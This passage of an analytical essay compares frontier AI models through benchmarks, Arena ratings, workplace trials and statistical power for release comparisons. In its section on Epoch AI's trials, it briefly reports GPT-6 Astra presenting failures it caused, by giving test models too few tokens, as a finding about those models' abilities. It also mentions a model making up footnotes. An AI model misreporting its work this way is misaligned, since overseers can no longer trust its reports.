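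The Intelligence Index can also hide how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm calls the share it answers wrongly, rather than admitting it doesn't know, the hallucination rate. In October and November 2026 this rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Fable 5.2.

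Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, while the one with a rate of 4% gives about 2 wrong answers and declines 38. So 28% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with about 3% of the second's. Someone who checks every answer may not mind the guesses, since some will be useful leads. For someone who can't check, the difference could easily matter more than several points on the index.

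A single number can partly summarize a model's abilities because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond among 34 models. Part of that correlation arises because the models span nearly two years and the newer ones are better at both. Even so, a model's coding score predicts its science score only to within about 16 points either way. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond.

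Ho and colleagues looked for specialisation in the scores that their formula predicted badly. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. They call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. The contrast between models and people is much greater. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, most people solve abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI almost perfectly but do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. A single scale cannot fit both patterns, so the post fits four skills instead of one.

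Which model leads can therefore depend on the choice of tests. In the September ECI data, Claude Fable 5 is 5 points ahead of the open model Kimi K3. Cloutier and colleagues concede that Kimi K3 may score higher on their composite of four agent benchmarks, but their firm prefers Fable 5 for daily work. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that makers of open models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the ECI would understate the gap between open and closed models.

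### Ratings from human votes

On Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, visitors enter their own prompts and vote between answers from two unnamed models. This method doesn't require an answer key, and the prompts change all the time. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that hiding the models' names also keeps their reputations from influencing the vote.

The operators use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate every model's strength at once from all the wins and losses, and publish the results on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, every 400 points of lead multiply the odds of winning by ten. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its contests against the lower-rated model, and a model with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%. A rating gap therefore has a concrete meaning, which an ECI gap lacks, but it measures only the chance of winning a vote, not how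 much better a model is at any task.

Detecting a small rating gap takes many votes. For 80% power, the formula gives about 100 direct contests to detect a 100-point lead and about 9,500 to detect a 10-point lead. Votes from contests with other opponents also help, because the rating method links AI models through shared opponents. As new models join, the top models still face opponents of similar strength, so the ratings avoid the problem of a fixed reference.

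Two ratings can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap, though readers often treat them as tied. In Artificial Analysis' AA-3D, human graders compare interactive 3D scenes built by models. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,204, with an interval of 1,176 to 1,232, so Fable's lead was clear even by the overlap rule. Sonnet's 2-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 was meaningless. A week later, GPT-6.2 Astra entered at 1,318. If its interval is as wide as Fable's, the two overlap slightly, but Astra's 47-point lead still exceeds the margin for the difference between two independent ratings, which is about 25.5 × √2, or 36 points. With that lead, Astra would be expected to win about 57% of contests against Fable.

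Human voters can also reward style. A long answer with headings, lists and bold text may look more thorough than a short one that is equally correct, and many visitors can't check whether an answer is right. Since August 2024, Arena has offered a correction called style control, which adds the answers' length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry calculation to estimate how often a model would win if both answers had the same style. When Arena introduced it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up and GPT-4o mini moved down. The correction is imperfect because an answer is sometimes longer because it contains more useful information. It also doesn't change who votes or what they ask. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that companies can tune models to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site.

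### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) accuses Arena's operators of giving a few companies an advantage by letting them test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. Hiding weaker results violates the Bradley-Terry calculation's assumption that the sample of results is unbiased. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted several versions to the real site and found that even identical or nearly identical models could gain from repeated entries.

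The operators replied in spring 2025 that companies were free to test as many versions as they liked, and that testing helped companies learn what users prefer. They also called the simulation flawed. In their view, the highest-scoring version is often the best one, so its score isn't inflated just because the company tested others.

Both sides are partly right, because the highest score reflects both luck and real differences between versions. Suppose a company submits ten identical versions and each rating has a standard error of 13 points, about the same as Fable 5.2's on AA-3D. The highest rating will be 20 points too high on average. Luck alone would add 100 points only if the standard error were about 65 points, which is plausible only after very few votes. Otherwise, a gain that large would require real differences in how much voters like the versions.

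New votes after the release can remove the luck from a rating, but a company still benefits from having tried ten versions on the voters who will produce the final rating. Its model really is better at winning votes on Arena, though the improvement may not carry over to a user with different prompts or taste. Companies that tested only one version miss this chance to adapt. If the operators published every private test, readers could see how many versions a company tried before it got a high rating.

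### Weighting tests by how well they separate top models

An index gives a misleading picture of the frontier if most of its tests are saturated. Someone who builds one can drop such tests, as Artificial Analysis does, or give them less weight. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, does the latter with 452 public benchmarks, grouped by the kind of work they resemble. The weight of each benchmark is

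weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Hudson weights each test by multiplying three factors, each scaled from 0 to 1. Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best models released in the past 12 months. Coverage is the share of recent models that have a score, and recency depends on how new those models are. A test with a discrimination of 0.9, a coverage of 0.2 and a recency of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054. Hudson then compares the models in pairs on every test, and a win on a test with a high weight moves their ratings more.

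This weighting gradually reduces the influence of old tests as the leading models' scores converge, so nobody has to decide when to retire them. It also prevents an obscure test with only three scores from dominating the result. Hudson acknowledges that a specialised test, such as one for banking compliance, also gets little weight if few companies report it, even if it is highly relevant to a bank.

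The discrimination factor is also higher for noisier tests. Suppose ten equally good models score around 50% on two tests, one with 500 tasks and one with 66. Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons implies that their scores would typically spread over about 5 points on the larger test and about 13 on the smaller. Hudson's formula would therefore give the smaller test more than twice the discrimination, although the spread on both tests is noise. The pairwise contests make this worse because a lead of one task counts as a full win, just like a lead of 40 points.

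Errors that affect only some models have the same effect. If only some of the top models have memorised a test's answers, their scores move apart and the test gains weight, whereas Hudson expects contaminated tests to lose weight as all the top models reach the ceiling. Differences between harnesses can also move scores apart. The ARC-AGI-3 row in OpenAI's launch table, which has mismatched harnesses, would get a very high discrimination score.

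A safer weighting would compare the observed spread with the spread expected by chance, and would use only scores from matched set-ups. The Bayesian ECI does part of this by estimating how noisy each benchmark is, so results that don't fit the general pattern count for less. But the calculation can't distinguish an unreliable benchmark from one that measures a separate skill, because general capability predicts the scores badly in both cases. So a test of an unusual skill may have little influence on the index, even though a buyer who needs that skill would learn more from the test than from the combined score.

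## Trials on real work

Two models can tie on a combined index and still differ a lot at a particular job. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on its index, but Fable scored 17 points higher on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. A few weeks later, Astra beat Fable on another firm's test of professional work. Tests like these are the public evidence that most closely resembles a buyer's own workload, but most are small and expensive, and people have to grade much of the work by hand.

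### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an early trial from February, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his regular tasks. Claude Code rebuilt the interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its forecasts were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article, but after about forty comments over two rounds, Ho still thought it would be easier to rewrite it from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas copied a finished article to Substack but made up the footnotes. Ho gave each task a 5 to 10% chance of being solved by the end of 2026.

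The Epoch Automation Reports describe a larger test of this kind. Mantell and Stewart report on the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

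In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) required a model's work to meet the standards set for human staff. A rubric lists what a finished piece must get right, and the score is the share of items that the work satisfies. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead in October, with an average of 65%. When Hong tested their successors in November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor. If the tasks and rubrics didn't change between the rounds, OpenAI's upgrade didn't improve performance on this kind of work, although it raised the company's score on Epoch AI's index.

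None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to check its own work wouldn't catch many of these problems.

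### Why 65% is still a failed task

Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager would have to notice the mistake, repeat the experiment and rewrite the conclusion, however good the rest of the report was.

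The score also doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because some rubric items are much easier than others. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. They were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for taste. Even with many examples of Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

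A model can improve a lot without completing a single task. For example, suppose a task has 20 rubric items and the model has the same independent chance of satisfying each one.

| Chance of satisfying each item | Average number of faults | Chance of a faultless result |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 7 | 0.02% |
| 82% | 3.6 | 2% |
| 97% | 0.6 | 54% |

Real rubric items aren't independent, because an attempt that starts well will probably satisfy many of them, so faultless results should be more common than the table suggests. But the table still shows why a 17-point lead can matter to one user and not to another. With the better model, an editor who plans to fix the draft anyway would have about half as many faults to repair, while someone who wants the model to do the task unsupervised can't use either model.

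Epoch AI has already removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first try. The staff now partly automate that step. Removing solved tasks leaves room to measure improvement, but it also makes it less surprising that no model passed any of the remaining ones. A company that wants to know how much of its work a model can do should keep counting the tasks the model has mastered.

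### What eleven tasks can support

The several items in each rubric all concern the same piece of work, so a single misunderstanding can make a model fail many of them. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 11 than to the total number of items.

Whether a 17-point gap is convincing depends on how much it varies from task to task. With 11 tasks, it is statistically significant if the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences is below about 25 points. If Fable leads by roughly 10 to 25 points on every task, luck is an unlikely explanation. If it leads by 60 points on four tasks and trails by 8 on the other seven, the average is still about 17, but another set of tasks could easily give a different winner. If the test counts only which model did better on each task, Fable would have to win at least 10 of the 11 for a significant result, because two equally good models would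 produce a split of 9 to 2 or wider about one time in fifteen.

The evidence that neither model can replace an employee on such tasks is stronger. A model that could complete half of them would fail all 11 only once in about 2,000 tests, and zero passes out of 11 is hard to reconcile with a true success rate above 24%. This finding applies to tasks like the ones still in the test, at an organisation that publishes research about AI, so a law firm or a hospital would need to try the models on its own tasks.

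### GDPx and its two rankings

SemiAnalysis built its benchmark GDPx around fields where it expects companies to pay the most for very capable models, such as chip design, quantitative trading and AI research itself. It worked with 14 specialist data companies to write 206 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 12%, at the launch on November 1. By November 26, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 10.9% and Gemini 4 Neon sixth with 10.1%.

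If all tasks count equally, Astra's lead over Fable is about six tasks. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, two models scoring near 18% on 206 tasks need to differ by roughly 5 points before the gap is convincing, or somewhat less if the testers average several runs. So the benchmark doesn't establish whether Astra or Fable is better. It separates both from Carbon, though Fable's lead of 5.5 points is only just large enough. Carbon's lead over Neon is less than two tasks.

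Low scores leave room to measure improvement, but they don't guarantee that a benchmark can distinguish between current models. In the launch results, Kan and colleagues found that almost every model scored exactly zero in finance and law. Those tasks may become useful when a stronger model arrives, but until then the ranking depends on the other fields.

Refusals also affect the scores. Some models have safety classifiers, automatic filters that block requests on dangerous subjects, which sometimes stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore published another table that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in finance and law. OpenAI leads in both tables. Because the revised table changes both the fields and the grading, readers can't tell which change moved a model up.

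Kan and colleagues think either table could be called correct, and that the choice should depend on what the reader needs. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task, but it still leaves a security company without an answer. At launch, Muse Wonder Full was clearly the best model available for cybersecurity, although it wasn't close to the leaders overall. Gemini 4 Carbon was best at biology, probably because its filters were less strict. A chip designer could ignore both results and look at Opus 5.5, which did best at chip design.

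The jump from 12% to 19.3% in less than four weeks is too large to be only noise, but it may overstate how much the models improved. Anyone who builds a very hard test has a reason to drop tasks that existing models can solve. Dropping them lowers the scores of the models used for the check, partly by chance, because those models would have failed some of the dropped tasks on another attempt. A later model doesn't have that disadvantage. Comparing a new model with the launch-day leader would be risky for the same reason on any benchmark whose makers selected tasks this way.

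### Why Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis disagree

Fable leads on Epoch AI's tasks and Astra leads on GDPx. Chance could explain this, because GDPx doesn't clearly separate the two models and Epoch AI used few tasks. But each model could also really be better at the tasks on which it leads.

Epoch AI and GDPx use very different tasks. Epoch AI asks for charts, articles and research plans that its own editors would publish, while GDPx contains technical problems from fields such as hardware design and materials science. Even within GDPx, different models won different fields at launch. GPT-6 Astra was best at AI research and materials science, and Opus 5.5 was best at quantitative trading and hardware. Kan and colleagues also consider GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, where Lee had placed its predecessor slightly behind Fable 5.1. Some of Epoch AI's tasks involve building software, so a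 model with these strengths and weaknesses could do well on GDPx and still disappoint Epoch AI's staff.

The choice of scoring rule can also reverse the ranking of two models, even on identical tasks. Suppose model X completes two out of ten tasks perfectly and satisfies 55% of the rubric on each of the others, while model Y satisfies 82% of the rubric on all ten but completes none perfectly. Model X ranks higher if only perfect completions count, and model Y ranks higher on average rubric score.

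| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the rubric | 64% | 82% |
| Tasks completed perfectly | 20% | 0% |

The steady model has the higher average rubric score, but the uneven one produces more perfect results. Which is better depends on how much effort it takes to recognise and repair bad work. If a program can check whether a chip design works, a company can keep the two successes and discard the rest. If an editor has to read all ten drafts carefully, model Y will probably save more time.

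Scoring is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement between Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis, because OpenAI also led when Kan and colleagues gave partial credit in two fields. Separating the effects would require scoring both models on the same tasks in both ways.

### Equal to experts, and at 2.5%

OpenAI's GDPval (September 2025) was an earlier attempt to measure professional work. Hundreds of experts helped build its tasks, which cover jobs across the US economy. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts by February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better. Yet AI's effect on the economy was still small. Epoch AI attributes the mismatch to the tasks. Testers can run a benchmark quickly and often only if its tasks are clean and self-contained, and much real work is neither.

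Florian Brand and Greg Burnham reached a similar conclusion that month in a report for Epoch AI, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect models that do better on such benchmarks to be more economically useful, but think the tasks are too self-contained to show that a model can automate a whole job.

Companies still use GDPval and its offshoots in their launch announcements. Artificial Analysis' version rates models against one another, so scores can keep rising after models pass the human level. Kan and colleagues think GDPval is badly out of date because OpenAI designed it before agents were common. They are promoting a competing benchmark, but a test from that period would require less independent work than late-2026 models can do.

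GPT-5.2 looked much weaker on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 freelance projects from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs. The projects include 3D models, architectural drawings, animations, audio and web applications. Human evaluators compare each result with the work that a paid professional delivered for the same brief. GPT-5.2's automation rate, the share of projects on which evaluators judged its work at least as good as the professional's, was 2.5%, or six projects.

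Within a few months of each other, a model performed level with experts on GDPval and failed 97.5% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks used professionals as the standard, so the main difference is probably the work itself. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects often require a model to operate specialist software and deliver several files that fit together. GDPval would be more informative for someone who needs a written report, and the Remote Labor Index for someone who needs an animated advertisement.

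The latter also gives larger differences between newer models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% (20 projects) for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% (15 projects) for GPT-5.5. Fable's lead over Opus is well beyond what chance would explain, but Opus's five-project lead over GPT-5.5 is not.

The set-ups differed, however. Each model ran in its own company's coding program. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, because Fable's tokens cost more and the testers wanted most projects to finish within the limit. That is a reasonable way to find out what each model can do, but a buyer with $50 per project can't assume Fable would keep its lead.

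The testers also improved the set-up between the older and newer results. The three new models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a separate critic agent that reviewed the work and asked for changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had set the previous best score, 4.17%, in a different harness. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from better tools rather than better models. Running an older model in the new set-up would show how much.

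In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, and it also leads on GDPx. Kan and colleagues criticise both Agents' Last Exam and GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy or from an official list of jobs, which gives weight to fields where few customers need the strongest model. The wider coverage does help buyers in those fields.

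### When an AI model grades the work

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with a judge built from a frontier model. The judge opens both sets of files in the right applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate agreed with that of human graders for four earlier models, then used it on two newer ones.

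| | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes. The Center for AI Safety thinks that AI judges miss such faults because they are bad at using the same software as the models they grade.

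An automated judge can still be useful for comparing releases if it makes the same kind of error with every model, but it is doubtful that this one does. It scored the older models accurately and the newer ones far too high, so it would exaggerate the improvement from one generation to the next. It also scored GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 within a point of each other. The human evaluators' scores were further apart, but neither gap is large enough to rank the two models.

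OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GDPval. Its automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI didn't consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

### A study in which eight models came out alike

A July 2026 human evaluation seems to support the idea that frontier models have become interchangeable. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated ten AI systems' answers to 62 questions about mathematics, coding, safety, professional knowledge and other subjects, without knowing which system had written which answer. Eight of the ten systems, including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, were statistically equivalent.

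The equivalence test itself is sound. Aledhari and colleagues chose a limit of 5 percentage points in advance and showed that all 28 pairs among the eight systems differed by no more than that. With a stricter limit of 3 points, 24 pairs still passed. Every participant rated every answer, for a total of 29,140 ratings, so no system benefited from more generous raters.

But the other two systems, Claude and Gemini, did far better than the eight. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer checked by experts. The study converts these scores to a deviation, where 0% is a perfect match and 100% is the worst possible rating. Claude had a deviation of 47.0% and Gemini 49.4%, while the other eight fell between 77.6% and 80.5%. Claude or Gemini came first on 60 of the 62 questions.

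Even that similarity is hard to interpret, because the raters judged how faithfully an answer followed one particular reference. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer that took another approach could get a low rating. The ratings were also saturated near the bottom of the scale, with the eight systems averaging only 1.8 to 1.9. If a rater gives two answers the lowest or second-lowest mark for being unlike the reference, there is little room to show that one is better.

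The results also suggest that the ratings reflect something other than ability. The eight systems' deviations rose and fell together from question to question, with an average correlation of 0.90, and stayed closely related after the team adjusted for question difficulty. ChatGPT's deviation in mathematics was 79.6%, which would be strange for a frontier model if it meant that most of its solutions were bad. Such ratings could arise in every subject if the systems shared a style or level of detail that differed from the reference answers.

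The team used each system through its ordinary website, as most people would. This makes the test more realistic, but the websites may add instructions, search the web or choose between models on their own. Some names, such as Copilot and Perplexity, refer to products rather than particular models. The results show how these products' answers compared with one set of references at one time. The team didn't give the systems a piece of work to do, and the results don't show that eight frontier models would do one equally well.

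### Randomised trials with workers

In all these tests, the model works alone or answers a question, but most people work with a model and correct it as they go. A randomised trial can measure whether they get more done. METR ran the best-known one in 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

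METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that AI sped developers up, though the margins of error still included no effect. By then, many developers were keeping tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped a lot with those tasks, so the trial may have underestimated its benefit.

METR compared work with AI to work without it, so these results don't show which model to buy. But they are a reason to be cautious about users' impressions of new releases. If experienced developers can be wrong about whether a tool slows them down, they may also be wrong about whether they work faster with this month's model than with last month's.

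A trial could instead assign one of two models at random, so nobody would have to work without AI. But working times vary so much that small differences take many tasks to detect. Suppose that, after allowing for each task's expected length, a task one standard deviation above average still takes about 1.8 times as long as a typical one. For 80% power, a company would need about 110 tasks per model to detect a 20% cut in working time, and about 2,100 to detect a 5% cut. A large company could collect that many in a few days, but a team of ten probably wouldn't finish before the next model came out.

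Blinding is also harder than in a test of single answers. Arena can hide the models' names for a short conversation, but someone who works with a model all day may recognise it by its style. A company can reduce the problem by recording results that don't depend on opinion, such as the time until a colleague accepts the work or the number of corrections it needs.

### What a new benchmark can give up

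Traditional reasoning benchmarks were much easier to run than any of these trials. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's work on benchmarks, describes them in the May 2026 essay for Epoch AI that declared GPQA saturated. Their tasks were text-only, easy for a program to grade, and solvable by human experts within several hours. Models have become too good for tests with all of these properties. Burnham proposes giving up at least one of four things: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, or the requirement that human experts do better than the models. Each choice restores some room for scores to improve, but each also has a drawback.

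**Adding images** takes the least work. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI's team laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA product, then asked models at which step of the instructions each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, while people could do the task in well under half an hour. One person can build such a test in a week, and a program can still grade it. But the result may not matter to a buyer whose work is all text, and the test may not stay difficult for long, since Burnham expects models' visual abilities to keep improving quickly.

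**Longer tasks** cost more per attempt. Running the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects once costs up to $12,000 per model at a limit of $50 per project, or $36,000 at Fable 5's limit of $150, excluding the cost of human graders. A tester with a fixed budget must therefore use fewer tasks or fewer repeats, which widens the margin of error. Longer tasks also give time limits, memory and the harness more opportunities to affect the result.

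Even a long test can quickly become too easy. Burnham suggested using games to measure planning over many steps, and Epoch AI then had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards over a long series of fights. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and GPT-6 Astra 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The basic difficulty can no longer separate the best models, but the hardest can still measure progress. Because the models already knew a lot about the game, the researchers also tried its 2026 sequel, where Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest difficulty. That difficulty is easier than the original game's, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

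**Work that is hard to grade** needs expensive experts, and they may disagree. Epoch AI's staff had to judge every chart and report from six models by hand, which is one reason there were only 11 tasks. Burnham suggests using systems in which people already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Law reviews, conferences and short-story competitions could do something similar. But the organisers would have to agree, and their schedules might not suit a company that releases a model every few weeks. A yearly prize also produces far too few decisions to distinguish two models of similar ability.

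**Tasks beyond human experts** can still be graded automatically. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems contains math problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can check a solution. Such problems are hard to find, and a percentage score on only a few of them isn't very informative. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, so the problem is no longer a fair test for them.

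Optimisation problems avoid some of this, because a result can be better or worse instead of right or wrong. PostTrainBench, for example, measures how well an AI system can improve another model through further training. Burnham wouldn't call such a test saturated when a model matches the human result, because a stronger system can still score higher. But nobody knows the highest possible score, so testers can't easily tell saturation from stagnation when several models stop at the same level.

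## Designing a release comparison, step by step

An imaginary team of software engineers gives an AI model called Present about 300 programming tasks a month. A competing company has just released Rival, whose launch table puts it a few points ahead, and the team must decide whether to switch. It could run a trial on its own work, but a trial with 60 tasks would miss most gaps smaller than about 13 points. The results in this example are also imaginary, but the methods come from published work.

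### The smallest gap that would change the decision

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to settle the purpose first because every later choice depends on it. Here the purpose is to decide on a purchase, so the team can calculate how much better Rival would have to be to be worth buying.

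When a model fails a task, an engineer spends an average of one hour repairing the work, which costs $80. Rival costs $2 more per task, or $600 a month for the team's 300 tasks. Moving to it would take 135 hours of work on prompts and tools, or $10,800. The team expects to reconsider in six months, so it spreads this cost over that period, at $1,800 a month. Switching therefore costs $2,400 a month, and Rival covers that cost only if it avoids at least 30 failures in 300 tasks, a gap of 10 percentage points.

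Rival's lead in the launch table wouldn't justify switching even if it carried over exactly to the team's work. At 100 times the volume, the threshold would be only 2.6 points, because the cost of moving would hardly matter. The team should write down its threshold before the first run, because otherwise it could easily choose one that suits the result.

### Choosing the tasks

The team draws its tasks at random from the past three months of work, since the ones people remember are probably unusual. It also takes account of how often each kind of task comes up and how much a failure costs:

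| Kind of task | Share of all tasks | Repair time after a failure | Share × time | Tasks in a sample of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bug fixes | 60% | 0.5 hours | 0.30 | 18 |
| New features | 25% | 1.2 hours | 0.30 | 18 |
| Library upgrades | 10% | 2 hours | 0.20 | 12 |
| Database and security changes | 5% | 4 hours | 0.20 | 12 |

Each task in the sample now represents the same amount of possible repair time, so the team can use a plain average as its score. Sampling by frequency alone would have given the team only three database and security changes.

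Present may pass most of these tasks, which would leave little room for a better model to score higher. The team therefore adds 20 tasks that Present failed in ordinary use, and scores them separately. These added tasks show how many of Present's failures Rival would fix, but not which model is better, because the team hasn't collected the tasks that Present passes and Rival would fail.

Preparing a task takes an engineer about an hour. The engineer restores the code to its earlier state, removes the later fix, writes hidden tests, and checks that the tests accept more than one correct solution.

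### Models, settings and grading

Besides Present and Rival, the team tests Present's predecessor and a much cheaper model. The engineers noticed a clear improvement when they upgraded to Present, so if the trial can't distinguish Present from its predecessor, it is too weak for a tie between Present and Rival to mean much.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asks testers to state whether they are comparing models inside a shared harness or complete products. If the team plans to keep its own harness, it should run every model in it. If it would also adopt the coding program that Rival's maker sells, it should test each model in its maker's program and present the result as a comparison of products. Either way, the team must use the same graders and scoring rules for every model.

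The team records each model's exact version, the dates, the harness version, the effort setting, the prompts and tools, and the limits on time, cost and internet access. It also logs refusals separately from wrong answers.

Hidden tests grade most of the tasks. For the rest, two engineers judge the changes in random order without knowing which model made them. They may still recognise a model by its style, so at the end the team asks them to guess which model made each change. If they are right much more often than one time in four, their judgements weren't really blind. A team that uses a language model to grade should first compare the model's verdicts with people's on a representative sample, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends.

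### What 60 tasks can show

Suppose Present and Rival each attempt the 60 tasks once and get different results on a quarter of them, or 15 tasks. The formula for paired comparisons gives the gap between their scores a standard error of √(0.25 / 60), or 6.5 points. The gap must be 1.96 times that, about 13 points, to be distinguishable from chance. An exact coin-toss calculation is slightly stricter, requiring Rival to win the 15 disagreements by at least 12 to 3, a lead of 15 points.

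This trial is too small for the team's decision. If Rival were truly 10 points better, the trial would show a statistically significant lead only about one time in three. The team would need 196 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

### Why repeats don't replace tasks

How much it helps to run each task several times depends on how often a model's result changes between identical attempts. Liu and Han found that about one outcome in eight changed on their hardest tasks. If the same is true here, repeats can average out only the half of the variance in the gap that comes from differences between attempts. The other half comes from the choice of tasks.

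| Design | Attempts per model | Smallest gap that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, one attempt each | 60 | 12.7 points |
| 60 tasks, three attempts each | 180 | 10.3 points |
| 60 tasks, unlimited attempts | unlimited | 8.9 points |
| 180 tasks, one attempt each | 180 | 7.3 points |
| 150 tasks, three attempts each | 450 | 6.5 points |

For a single model's score, repeats can help even less. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five attempts for each. About 80% of the time, a model either passed all five attempts at a problem or failed all five. Unlimited attempts would have narrowed the typical model's margin of error by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. A tester who counted the 495 attempts as separate problems would report a margin about half as wide as it should be.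 With correct margins, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

The best balance between adding tasks and repeating them depends on how much a new task costs compared with another attempt. MMLU has thousands of ready-made questions, so repeating them is wasteful. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) finds that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on more questions first and then on different wordings. The imaginary team pays $80 to prepare a task and an average of $2.10 for each attempt. Zhou and colleagues estimate the best number of attempts as 0.53 × √(cost of a task / cost of an attempt), which is 3.3 for this team. The 0.53 comes from their own problems and is only a rough guide, but three attempts seems reasonable.

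Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These counts account only for noise between runs, not for variation due to the choice of tasks.

### When the finding is "no difference that matters"

To show that any difference is too small to matter, the team can use an equivalence test called TOST (two one-sided tests). One test checks whether the results rule out Rival being at least 10 points better, and the other checks whether they rule out Rival being at least 10 points worse. The team can run both tests at once by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checking that all of it lies between −10 and +10. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error.

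With 60 tasks and three attempts each, the interval extends 8.7 points either way, so the models would pass only if the observed gap were below 1.3 points. Even two equally good models would manage that only one time in five. To give them an 80% chance, the team needs

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × V / m²

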